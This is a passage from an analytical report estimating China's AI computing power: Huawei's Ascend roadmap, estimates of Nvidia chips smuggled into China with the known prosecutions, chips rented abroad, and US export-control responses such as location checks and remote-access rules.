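Huawei plans further doublings with the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. It plans to get around SMIC's low density by stacking logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are smaller and run cooler, and does not expect to use the technique in an Ascend until 2030. Nvidia will reportedly stack denser dies in 2028.

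### Could better software make up the difference?

Epoch AI also gives a reason Huawei could improve faster than its specifications suggest. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading AI companies used it intensively and exposed its faults. Chinese developers could now do the same for Huawei's software, since they are short of computing power and have a strong incentive to get more out of each Ascend chip. Beijing's refusal to approve large-scale imports of Nvidia's H200 adds to that incentive.

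Huawei is trying to make this easier. Xu promised in 2025 to publish most of CANN's code, and Huawei said in early 2026 that it had done so and that CANN worked with widely used tools such as PyTorch. It also planned to rent out Ascend 950 clusters in China from 30 September 2026 and abroad from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Developers could try the chips without buying them. But the leading companies still prefer Nvidia for training, which suggests that the improvement has been limited.

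Better software can only bring a chip closer to its peak performance. If a 910C used its hardware as well as an H100 does, its performance would rise from about 0.6 of an H100's to 0.76, a gain of roughly a quarter. A 950 would still have only half the performance of an H100. The gains could be larger in big clusters, where chips spend more time waiting for data from other chips.

Weak chips limit China's computing power and make training harder, but they don't limit how many accelerators it can have. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 950DTs would equal about 80,000 H100s in peak arithmetic and about 190,000 in memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure may be a fair guide to how quickly the chips could generate answers for users. For training a new model, they would probably be worth fewer than 80,000 H100s.

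## How many banned chips have been smuggled into China?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought several hundred thousand banned accelerators into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is well above the roughly 460,000 H100e that Chinese customers bought legally between 2020 and 2025. But published allegations cover only about 282,000 H100e, so more than half of the median is a judgement about unreported smuggling.

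The trade exists because Nvidia's chips are much better than the legal alternatives. Resellers in China can charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and selling the chips is not a crime there.

### The known cases

The largest case involves servers from Supermicro, an American company that builds them around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send the servers to China without a licence. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as the final user, and at least $510 million worth went on to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. The defendants allegedly used thousands of non-working replicas to fool auditors.

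One of the three, a broker, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), an Associated Press story. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. The third man, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, is a fugitive. Prosecutors allege that the defendants misled Supermicro about where the servers were going, and the company says it is cooperating with the investigation.

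Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion in servers contained about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, with a total computing power equivalent to 141,000 H100s. Prosecutors say that most of the servers went to China, but the only amount they specify is the $510 million. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the chips reached China.

The next largest case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. A Bloomberg investigation found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. The remaining 50,000, mostly B200s, would amount to about 111,000 H100e. Because the inventory doesn't show where those chips are, Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

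The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its no-sale list in June 2025. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese electronics executive to the Supermicro case. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that he used his companies as a front for orders from Megaspeed and from customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling.

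The indictment charges three individuals but not Megaspeed, and prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia. Megaspeed has said that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is investigating internally. Jensen Huang told lawmakers in early December that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed, but promised to look further. Megaspeed's ownership is hard to establish. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced a network of owners who may have ties to China.

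In its April count, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the unnamed buyer in the Supermicro case as separate companies, because Megaspeed seemed to get its hardware from other suppliers. In new charges, prosecutors say that some of the diverted Supermicro servers were for Megaspeed. If those servers also appear in Megaspeed's import records, Epoch AI counted them twice. In the worst case, the Supermicro figure already includes every missing Megaspeed chip, and the total for all known cases would fall from 282,000 H100e to about 171,000.

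The other cases are much smaller. Epoch AI lists about 10,000 H100s, worth $250 million, for Aperia and another 5,600, worth $140 million, for a separate buyer. Together they are worth $390 million, the same amount as in a fraud case that Singapore brought against three men in early 2025, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Both entries are therefore probably part of that case. In Florida, the Department of Justice accuses several people of using false paperwork and fake contracts to send Nvidia chips to China. Three large brokers are known only from journalists' reports. One of them arranged an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, large enough that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation.

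| Case | Chips | H100e | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | about 80,000 | 141,000 | US indictment; one guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, two defendants not in custody |
| Megaspeed | about 50,000 | 111,000 | Press report of missing chips; named in the US indictment but not charged |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | 10,000 | Probably part of the Singapore fraud case |
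| Separate buyer in Singapore | about 5,600 | 5,600 | Probably part of the Singapore fraud case |
| Three large brokers | about 9,200 | 9,200 | Press reports |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | 1,600 | Allegation |
| Florida case | 400 | 126 | US indictment |
| Two small sellers | 66 | 21 | Press reports |
| Epoch AI's total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | |

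The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up nine tenths of the computing power, so the total depends heavily on what happened to those chips.

Other cases came to light after Epoch AI made its list. In October 2026, US agents arrested the owner of a California technology company. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of sending servers to China through third countries. At the Supermicro case's average of about $31,000 per chip, $300 million would buy nearly 10,000 accelerators.

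Some smuggling attempts fail. In a separate case from March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with planning to send servers to China through Thailand, but Nvidia said the three never got any GPUs, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Epoch AI leaves out diversions that it knows failed.

Banned chips also reach China through a steady trade in small quantities. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, an average of about $270,000 per shipment, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, at an average of about $30,000.

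### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways and then blends the results. One calculation starts outside China, with chips that have left the legal supply chain:

total smuggled = alleged amount × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light

Epoch AI starts with the 282,000 H100e of alleged smuggling in the table. It reduces this amount case by case, because some chips may never have reached China, and then applies a general discount, with a median of 20 per cent, for false or exaggerated reports. Finally, it divides the result by the share of smuggled chips it assumes are detected, using a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

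A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on that rate. Suppose that three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the chips in the smaller cases went to China. After the general discount, about 153,000 H100e remain. The total is then:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
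| 50% | 310,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's full simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input many thousands of times, gives a median of 530,000 H100 equivalents and a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate gives almost the same range.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI bases its figure partly on research into tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 per cent. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier deals. That is reasonable, but dividing the number of chips in all detected schemes by 25 per cent implies that for every detected scheme like Supermicro's, three of similar size went undetected. If billion-dollar schemes are easier to detect than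 small ones, the calculation overstates the total.

### Counting the sellers in China

Epoch AI's other calculation starts with the market inside China:

chips per year = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through sellers

Reporters supplied much of the evidence. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising banned Nvidia chips online and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops the following month and spoke to 11. Many sellers had only dozens of chips a month, but one described an order of 2,000.

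For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips go through such sellers, which raises the total to nearly 150,000. This calculation only roughly approximates Epoch AI's simulation, in which a few very large sellers can push the total much higher.

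For 2025, Epoch AI widens its range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because reporters published fewer counts that year. It also allows for larger sellers during the months when Washington had stopped H20 sales. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of banned chips reached China in that period, including about $400 million from one seller. The B200 was the model most in demand. Epoch AI's median estimate is 700,000 H100 equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

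Epoch AI combines the two results by repeatedly drawing a random value from each and averaging the pair, giving more weight to the calculation based on diverted chips. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000, which is closer to the higher of the two original medians. This is because both distributions include a few very high values that pull the mean above the median, and averaging the draws lets those values raise the median of the result.

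Averaging also narrows the interval, because an overestimate in one calculation can offset an underestimate in the other. But the narrower interval is justified only if the errors are unrelated, and the two calculations share some evidence. Five of the cases in Epoch AI's list describe both the diversion and the resale of the same chips. Supermicro servers also appeared repeatedly in the Financial Times report on the $1 billion trade, so some of those chips may be the ones in the indictment. The interval should probably be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

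### Three estimates that share their inputs

CNAS and ChinaTalk published estimates before Epoch AI did, and all three look fairly close. Epoch AI compares them both by number of chips and by computing power:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips, total | | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | | 159,000 |
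| H100e, 2025 | | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, total | | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it appears because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both relied on CNAS. CNAS extrapolated its 2024 figure from known cases. ChinaTalk used that figure for 2024 and adapted the CNAS method for 2025. Epoch AI took its 2024 ranges for the number of Chinese sellers and their volumes from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the market, the other two estimates are partly wrong as well.

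Epoch AI's total is higher in H100e mainly because Epoch assumes smugglers brought in better chips. It counts about 83 per cent of the chips smuggled in 2024 as H100s or H200s, compared with about 67 per cent for CNAS, and estimates that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips made up about half of the trade in 2025. ChinaTalk treats all of the CNAS chips as equal to H100s, although CNAS's mix included many older A100s. Converting the CNAS chips to 103,000 H100e would lower ChinaTalk's total from 452,000 to about 415,000 H100e.

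A single news story can change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after prosecutors announced the Supermicro case.

As a check that did not depend on court cases, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The stock sellers claimed to have implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can exaggerate or advertise the same stock twice. One Chinese start-up founder also estimated in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s. Neither figure is strong evidence, but both make a total in the low tens of thousands look unlikely.

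Earlier forecasts were much lower. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected that Chinese buyers could smuggle about 5,500 advanced chips in 2025 if they made a serious effort and the United States took no new measures. Their 95 per cent interval ran from 150 to 200,000, and the ChinaTalk and Epoch AI medians for 2025 are both above it. Grunewald and Aird were closer on the method, as they thought a few cloud companies buying in bulk could divert about nine times as many chips as a network of shell companies placing small orders. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases both involve bulk buyers.

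### A gap in the trade records

Exports from one country to another normally appear in both countries' customs records. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 Epoch AI analysis. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

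Smuggling would explain the difference of $3.2 billion. Smugglers have a strong reason to mislabel banned servers when they leave Malaysia, but much less reason to do so on arrival in China, which does not enforce the American rules. Malaysian customs found mislabelled servers twice in 2026. In June they seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October they announced that they had intercepted another shipment, worth $12.2 million (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Both shipments were bound for elsewhere in Asia.

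But two countries' trade records can differ even when nothing was smuggled. The importing country may record where goods were made, while the exporting country records where they were shipped next. Servers that go from Malaysia to China through a third place can therefore be counted as trade between the two countries in only one set of records. Some of the servers may also have been legal to sell.

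At about $31,000 per chip, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 accelerators. Adding these to the known cases would probably count some chips twice. Megaspeed, for example, had data centres in Malaysia. The finding still makes the lower end of Epoch AI's range more believable, since one route alone could account for about 100,000 chips.

### Can smugglers hide $10 billion?

Amodei argued in early 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but hardly $10 billion. If Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips is right, the trade as a whole exceeded $10 billion. The chips would be worth more than $14 billion at the Supermicro case's average of about $31,000 each, and nearly $12 billion at the $25,000 per H100 in the Aperia case.

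The estimate is too uncertain to settle the question. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval runs from 211,000 to about 1.1 million chips, or roughly $6.5 billion to $34 billion at the same price. The known cases add up to about $5 billion, well above the $1 billion he thought smugglers could hide but only half of the $10 billion.

Amodei could also reply that no single scheme came near $10 billion. The total is spread over two years and many sellers, and Epoch AI's medians imply about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. The largest schemes left the traces he expected. Megaspeed's imports did not match Nvidia's inventory, Malaysia's records did not match China's, and the company buying Supermicro's servers had nowhere to put so many.

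"Hidden" should therefore cover only the chips that nobody found. If 157,000 of the 466,000 chips have been found, the remaining 309,000 would be worth about $9.6 billion. But that number depends largely on the assumed detection rate, so it can't independently test Amodei's claim about how hard the trade is to hide. If the rate is high, most of the trade has already been found and he was right, whereas a low rate would mean smugglers have hidden far more than $10 billion.

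The growth of the market also makes a trade of this size easier to miss. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. By late 2026 Nvidia was taking in more than $100 billion from data centres in a single quarter, so an extra $10 billion over two years would hardly stand out in its accounts. The physical volume is also less daunting than Amodei suggested. If each server holds eight chips, 466,000 chips fill about 58,000 servers, or 80 a day for two years, which is close to the 72 servers involved in the seizure at Kuala Lumpur airport.

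A more serious weakness in his argument is that finding a smuggling scheme does not bring back the chips already in China. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but Nvidia kept selling to the company until mid-2025. Prosecutors brought the Supermicro charges in March 2026, ten months after the shipments worth $510 million. An indictment can still stop future deliveries and deter other smugglers.

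Smuggled chips may be less useful in China than the totals suggest. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia will not service them, and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. Repair matters most in large training clusters. Many sellers also deal in small lots, which are harder to build into one cluster than a bulk order.

### What would catch more of them?

Amodei's forecast assumed good enforcement, but for most of this period the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had little money for it. CNAS reported in 2025 that BIS's enforcement budget had shrunk after adjusting for inflation, even as the bureau took on the chip controls and new restrictions on Russia. Smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three cases described in the press, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce export controls.

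The White House asked Congress to raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year. CNAS supported the increase and argued that it could pay for itself, since several of the 2024 cases could each have led to fines of more than $200 million. CNAS also wanted exporters and owners to be required to report to BIS whenever a controlled chip changes hands abroad. Grunewald and Aird had proposed a similar registry in 2023, which would let inspectors choose chips at random and ask to see them.

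Rewards for informants could also help, because a large smuggling scheme needs many people, any of whom could report it. CNAS suggested copying a US financial regulator's programme that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. In April 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill to create a similar programme for export controls.

Other governments have also begun to scrutinize chip shipments more closely. Under pressure from Washington, Malaysia started requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025. The requirement gave its customs officers grounds for the seizures in 2026. In November 2026 Malaysia said it was working with Singapore and the United States to curb smuggling (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). A few days later BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore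 and three other countries.

All these measures still depend on people noticing that something is wrong. Huang told senators that Nvidia found diversion hard to control because it probably happened several sales later, with a "customer's customer's customer". Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls rely on authorities to detect diversion through third countries but give them no technical means of doing so.

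Location checks would help show whether a chip had been smuggled. In one version, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a message from a Singapore server to a chip in Shenzhen and the reply would together take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre. A reply after 5 milliseconds would show that the chip was within about 500 kilometres of the server. To prove that the reply came from that chip, the chip has to sign it with a secret key that smugglers cannot copy. A smuggler could keep the chip offline, but investigators would then know which sale to examine because the chip had not replied.

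The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking for advanced chips sent abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored it, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

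The bill might not lead to electronic checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead. Rehman, who has no legal training, objected that the bill does not require inspections to be random or at short notice, so smugglers could prepare for them. The Supermicro case supports the objection. According to prosecutors, the defendants set up dummy servers for a company audit in August 2025 and reused some of them to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection.

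The Chip Security Act came close to becoming law in December 2026. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip bills in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The negotiated text, published on 8 December, included the act. The defence bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to final votes in both chambers (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* ["Proposed US defence law contains three acts on chip exports to China"], 2026). Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026).

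Even then, location checks would take time to have an effect. The March version gave the Commerce Department up to a year after the act became law to require them. The requirement covered only chips exported or transferred after that, so it would not affect the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have probably already brought into China.

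## How much computing does China rent abroad?

In spring 2026, Chinese companies probably had access to rented computing power outside China equal to about a million H100s. ChinaTalk's median estimate is 1,026,000 H100 equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The median is higher than its figure for legal imports, smuggling or domestic production. Until November 2026, almost nothing in the US rules prevented Chinese companies from renting this computing power.

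### Why renting is legal

According to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), US rules have not treated renting a chip as an export, because the chip stays with its owner, and cloud companies have based their compliance procedures on that understanding for nearly twenty years. So Alibaba could rent Nvidia's B200s from a Malaysian company that had bought them, even though it needs a licence to take delivery of the same chips in Malaysia.

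*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) explains that export controls give the US government more power over data centres that use exported chips than over those in the United States. When chips go abroad, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions to the export licence, including limits on who may rent them, though for years it chose not to. When chips stay in the United States, there is no export to license, even if the buyer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company. A Chinese company can therefore rent Blackwell chips in the United States, or build a data centre there through a subsidiary and use it from China.

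Renting also gets around limits on the quality and number of chips. Licences for the H200 reportedly cap each Chinese customer at 75,000 chips (King 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). Renters had no such cap and could use the more powerful Blackwell chips.

A renter has less control than an owner. The operator can end the service, although many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have signed contracts for five to seven years, probably most of an accelerator's useful life. The US government may also be able to monitor how the chips are used. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but they are technically able to, and US law lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from American providers. Tan thinks this is the most likely reason Chinese companies prefer data centres in third countries. Rented chips also can't do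 jobs that need the hardware on site, such as guiding an autonomous weapon.

### How large is the rented fleet?

ChinaTalk estimated a range of possible sizes for each site and added them up. The biggest unknown is a cluster involving ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The count also includes Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and data centres in America, Europe and other parts of Asia that appear in tender documents and press reports. ChinaTalk then multiplied the sum by a factor to account for undiscovered rentals. This factor is also a range, and there is little evidence for choosing it. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would answer.

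Few rentals come with a number of chips. Tan gives two, and Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports a third from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group. Counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100e gives:

| Renter | Where or from whom | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Data centre in Indonesia | about 2,300 Blackwells | about 5,800 |
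| Tencent | Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | about 37,500 |
| ByteDance | US cloud companies, by the end of 2026 | equivalent of about 60,000 Blackwells | about 150,000 |

The ByteDance figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to 200,000 chips. The three rentals total less than 200,000 H100e, so most of ChinaTalk's figure of one million must come from the less well-documented clusters in Southeast Asia and from the multiplier.

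King started instead from the world's supply, the roughly 20 million H100e that chip companies sold between 2022 and the end of 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out computing power, which left 16 million. She then subtracted the chips that cloud companies had set aside for leading American AI developers, which left 11 million. After she sorted through the smaller buyers, about 9 million remained.

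The figure of 9 million is an upper bound because it includes every chip that anyone could rent. Chinese companies could reach it only if they were the cloud industry's sole customers. ChinaTalk's median would be about 11 per cent of that figure.

King's lower bound, based on press reports of particular deals, is 670,000 H100e, and she thinks the true number is probably close to that. For her to be right, reporters must have found nearly every rental, even though the sellers disclose almost nothing. If ChinaTalk started from roughly the same reports, its median implies one undiscovered H100e for every two that reporters found, which seems a modest allowance. A count based on press reports can also be too high, since companies announce clusters before they finish building them.

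The Center for Technology and Statecraft's estimates allow a rough check on ChinaTalk's. The Center estimates that about 13 per cent of China's remote access is in the United States and that ByteDance accounts for most of this. If ByteDance's 150,000 H100e were the whole 13 per cent, China's remote access would total about 1.15 million H100e. If they were only half of it, the total would be about 2.3 million. These figures are for the end of 2026, several months after ChinaTalk's, so the two estimates are compatible.

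SemiAnalysis seems to expect more renting in America than that. According to Rogelberg, it forecasts that Chinese investment in using US data centres will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. Tencent's deal was worth $1.2 billion, or $80,000 per chip. At that price, $20 billion would rent 250,000 B200s, more than the top of the range for ByteDance. But the forecast may include buildings, or payments due in later years.

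### Do rented chips count towards a cap?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. In early 2025, Amodei had considered the difference important because the United States could cut off access to rented chips at once.

Amodei is right about running a model, because the service stops when access ends and the customer has no chips left to run it on. But a customer that rents chips for training can keep the trained model. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter fills about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can carry to China in about 13 minutes. The company can then run the model there on Ascends or H20s. It also keeps the results of its experiments, which help it train the next model.

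Cutting off access is also harder politically than technically. Tan points out that Washington can cut off access only once, and that China might retaliate. In 2025, when the United States extended its controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies, Beijing restricted rare earth exports. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year.

Even when the United States did act, it did not act "at once". The November 2026 rule gave data centres that already served Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence. In that time, 15,000 B200s running at their peak rate can provide about 81 million H100-hours, nearly thirty times what DeepSeek used for V3's final training run.

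A cap meant to limit the models China can train should count rented chips in full for as long as China has access to them. Rented chips matter much less to how much AI China could run during a confrontation with the United States, because the US government would then have strong reason to end the contracts.

### Does distance prevent training?

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably cannot use the rented chips for large-scale training "due to latency requirements", meaning limits on how long data can take to travel. A reader replied under the article that the delay between China and a foreign data centre is not a barrier, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad probably matter more.

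A signal takes about 26 milliseconds to travel from Shenzhen to Singapore and back, which makes no difference to a training job that lasts weeks. The chips exchange data constantly during training, but they all sit in the same data centre. The engineers in China only have to start the job, watch it and collect the result. The delay hardly matters for running a model either, since a user would wait that much longer once per reply.

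Distance becomes a problem if a company spreads one training run over several sites. The chips would have to combine their results repeatedly over long-distance links, and sending a terabyte takes 80 seconds even at 100 gigabits per second. A million H100 equivalents scattered across many data centres therefore can't easily work as one cluster.

Chinese companies train AI models abroad. According to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia for their most advanced models. INF Tech trains financial and scientific systems on its 2,300 chips in Indonesia, which Tan considers enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That claim is too strong as a general rule, because DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, each with about 40 per cent of the peak performance of one of INF Tech's Blackwells.

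The data rules probably affect which work goes abroad more than how much. Companies can train on public text anywhere, but conversations with Chinese users are harder to send out of the country, so foreign data centres are less suitable for training on those conversations or answering those users. Serving customers outside China doesn't raise this problem. ByteDance, which still owns 19.9 per cent of TikTok's US business, may use some of its American rentals for this purpose, and Rogelberg notes that some of the rented chips may not serve Chinese AI developers.

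### The position in late 2026

According to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026), BIS began to map Chinese rentals in the summer of 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, drew attention to them. By early November, Nvidia was reportedly imposing a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners (Downing, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, 2026). Meanwhile, Chinese companies were hurrying to secure foreign capacity before Washington stopped them (International Business Times, *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas*, 2026).

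The November rule came a few days later. Its licence threshold is equivalent to about 300 B200s. INF Tech's rental is more than seven times that size, and Tencent's is about fifty times. Small, unlinked sites can stay below the threshold, but none could train a large model, and it would take more than 1,300 of them to hold the million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate.

Companies reacted before the February 2027 deadline for existing services. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for such projects. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they cannot ship servers already on order. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis*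 (2026). At the price of Tencent's deal, that would have paid for about 157,000 B200s, or 390,000 H100e, though some of the business may have had nothing to do with China. This evidence suggests that growth has stalled, but it doesn't show how many chips Chinese companies have lost, and BIS may still grant licences.

SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese developers may move training back to China and keep running models abroad. That would fit the rule, because an operator can split users among many small sites much more easily than it can split a training run.

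The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. BIS probably cannot close that gap without a new law. The main proposal is the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

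The act would let BIS control remote access to a restricted item if its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, but it would not ban renting. Under the Senate version, the Commerce Department could require a licence before a Chinese company rented a cluster of restricted chips abroad (Senator McCormick's office, 2025). IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but criticises the Senate text for defining cloud services too narrowly. In June, two congressmen introduced a separate Cloud Security Act aimed at rentals from American cloud companies (Congressman Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, 2026). By early December, neither bill was law, and neither was among the three chip-export acts in the annual defence bill.

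All of these controls depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. The Biden administration proposed a general rule on customer identification in January 2024 but never put it into force. The November rule gives foreign operators a reason to check anyway. Tan describes how a customer could evade such checks by renting through shell companies, hiding its location with a virtual private network, or splitting a large job among several providers so that none sees its full size.

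## How many accelerators does China have in total, and how many in one place?

By spring 2026, Chinese companies probably owned accelerators with the combined computing power of about 1.8 million H100s, and they rented the equivalent of about another million abroad. But the largest known site in China in late 2026 had the computing power of about 123,000 H100s, a twelfth as much as the largest American site.

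### Adding up the channels

ChinaTalk adds together about 460,000 H100e that Chinese customers bought legally, 452,000 that smugglers brought in, 904,000 that Chinese companies made and 1.03 million that they rent. The total is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

That range is probably too wide. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four estimates' low ends and high ends, so the true total could be at either edge only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, a range of roughly 2.2 to 4 million is more realistic.

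Rentals and smuggling are the least certain parts, but the total stays large without them:

| What the sum includes | Central estimate | Low ends added | High ends added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four channels | 2.84 million H100e | 1.75 million | 4.82 million |
| Without rented chips | 1.82 million | 1.15 million | 3.02 million |
| Without rented or smuggled chips | 1.36 million | 0.96 million | 1.67 million |

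Even the strictest count comes to more than a million, and its low end is just under a million. Correcting the separate estimates makes little difference. Fixing ChinaTalk's conversions would lower the total by less than 60,000 H100e, while using Epoch AI's median for smuggling would raise it by about 200,000. ChinaTalk also counts chips that have since burned out, but the oldest chips, the A100s, add up to only 62,000 H100e.

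### A check from the demand side

In a companion article, ChinaTalk worked backwards from what Chinese AI systems do and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two authors compared their numbers only after they had finished.

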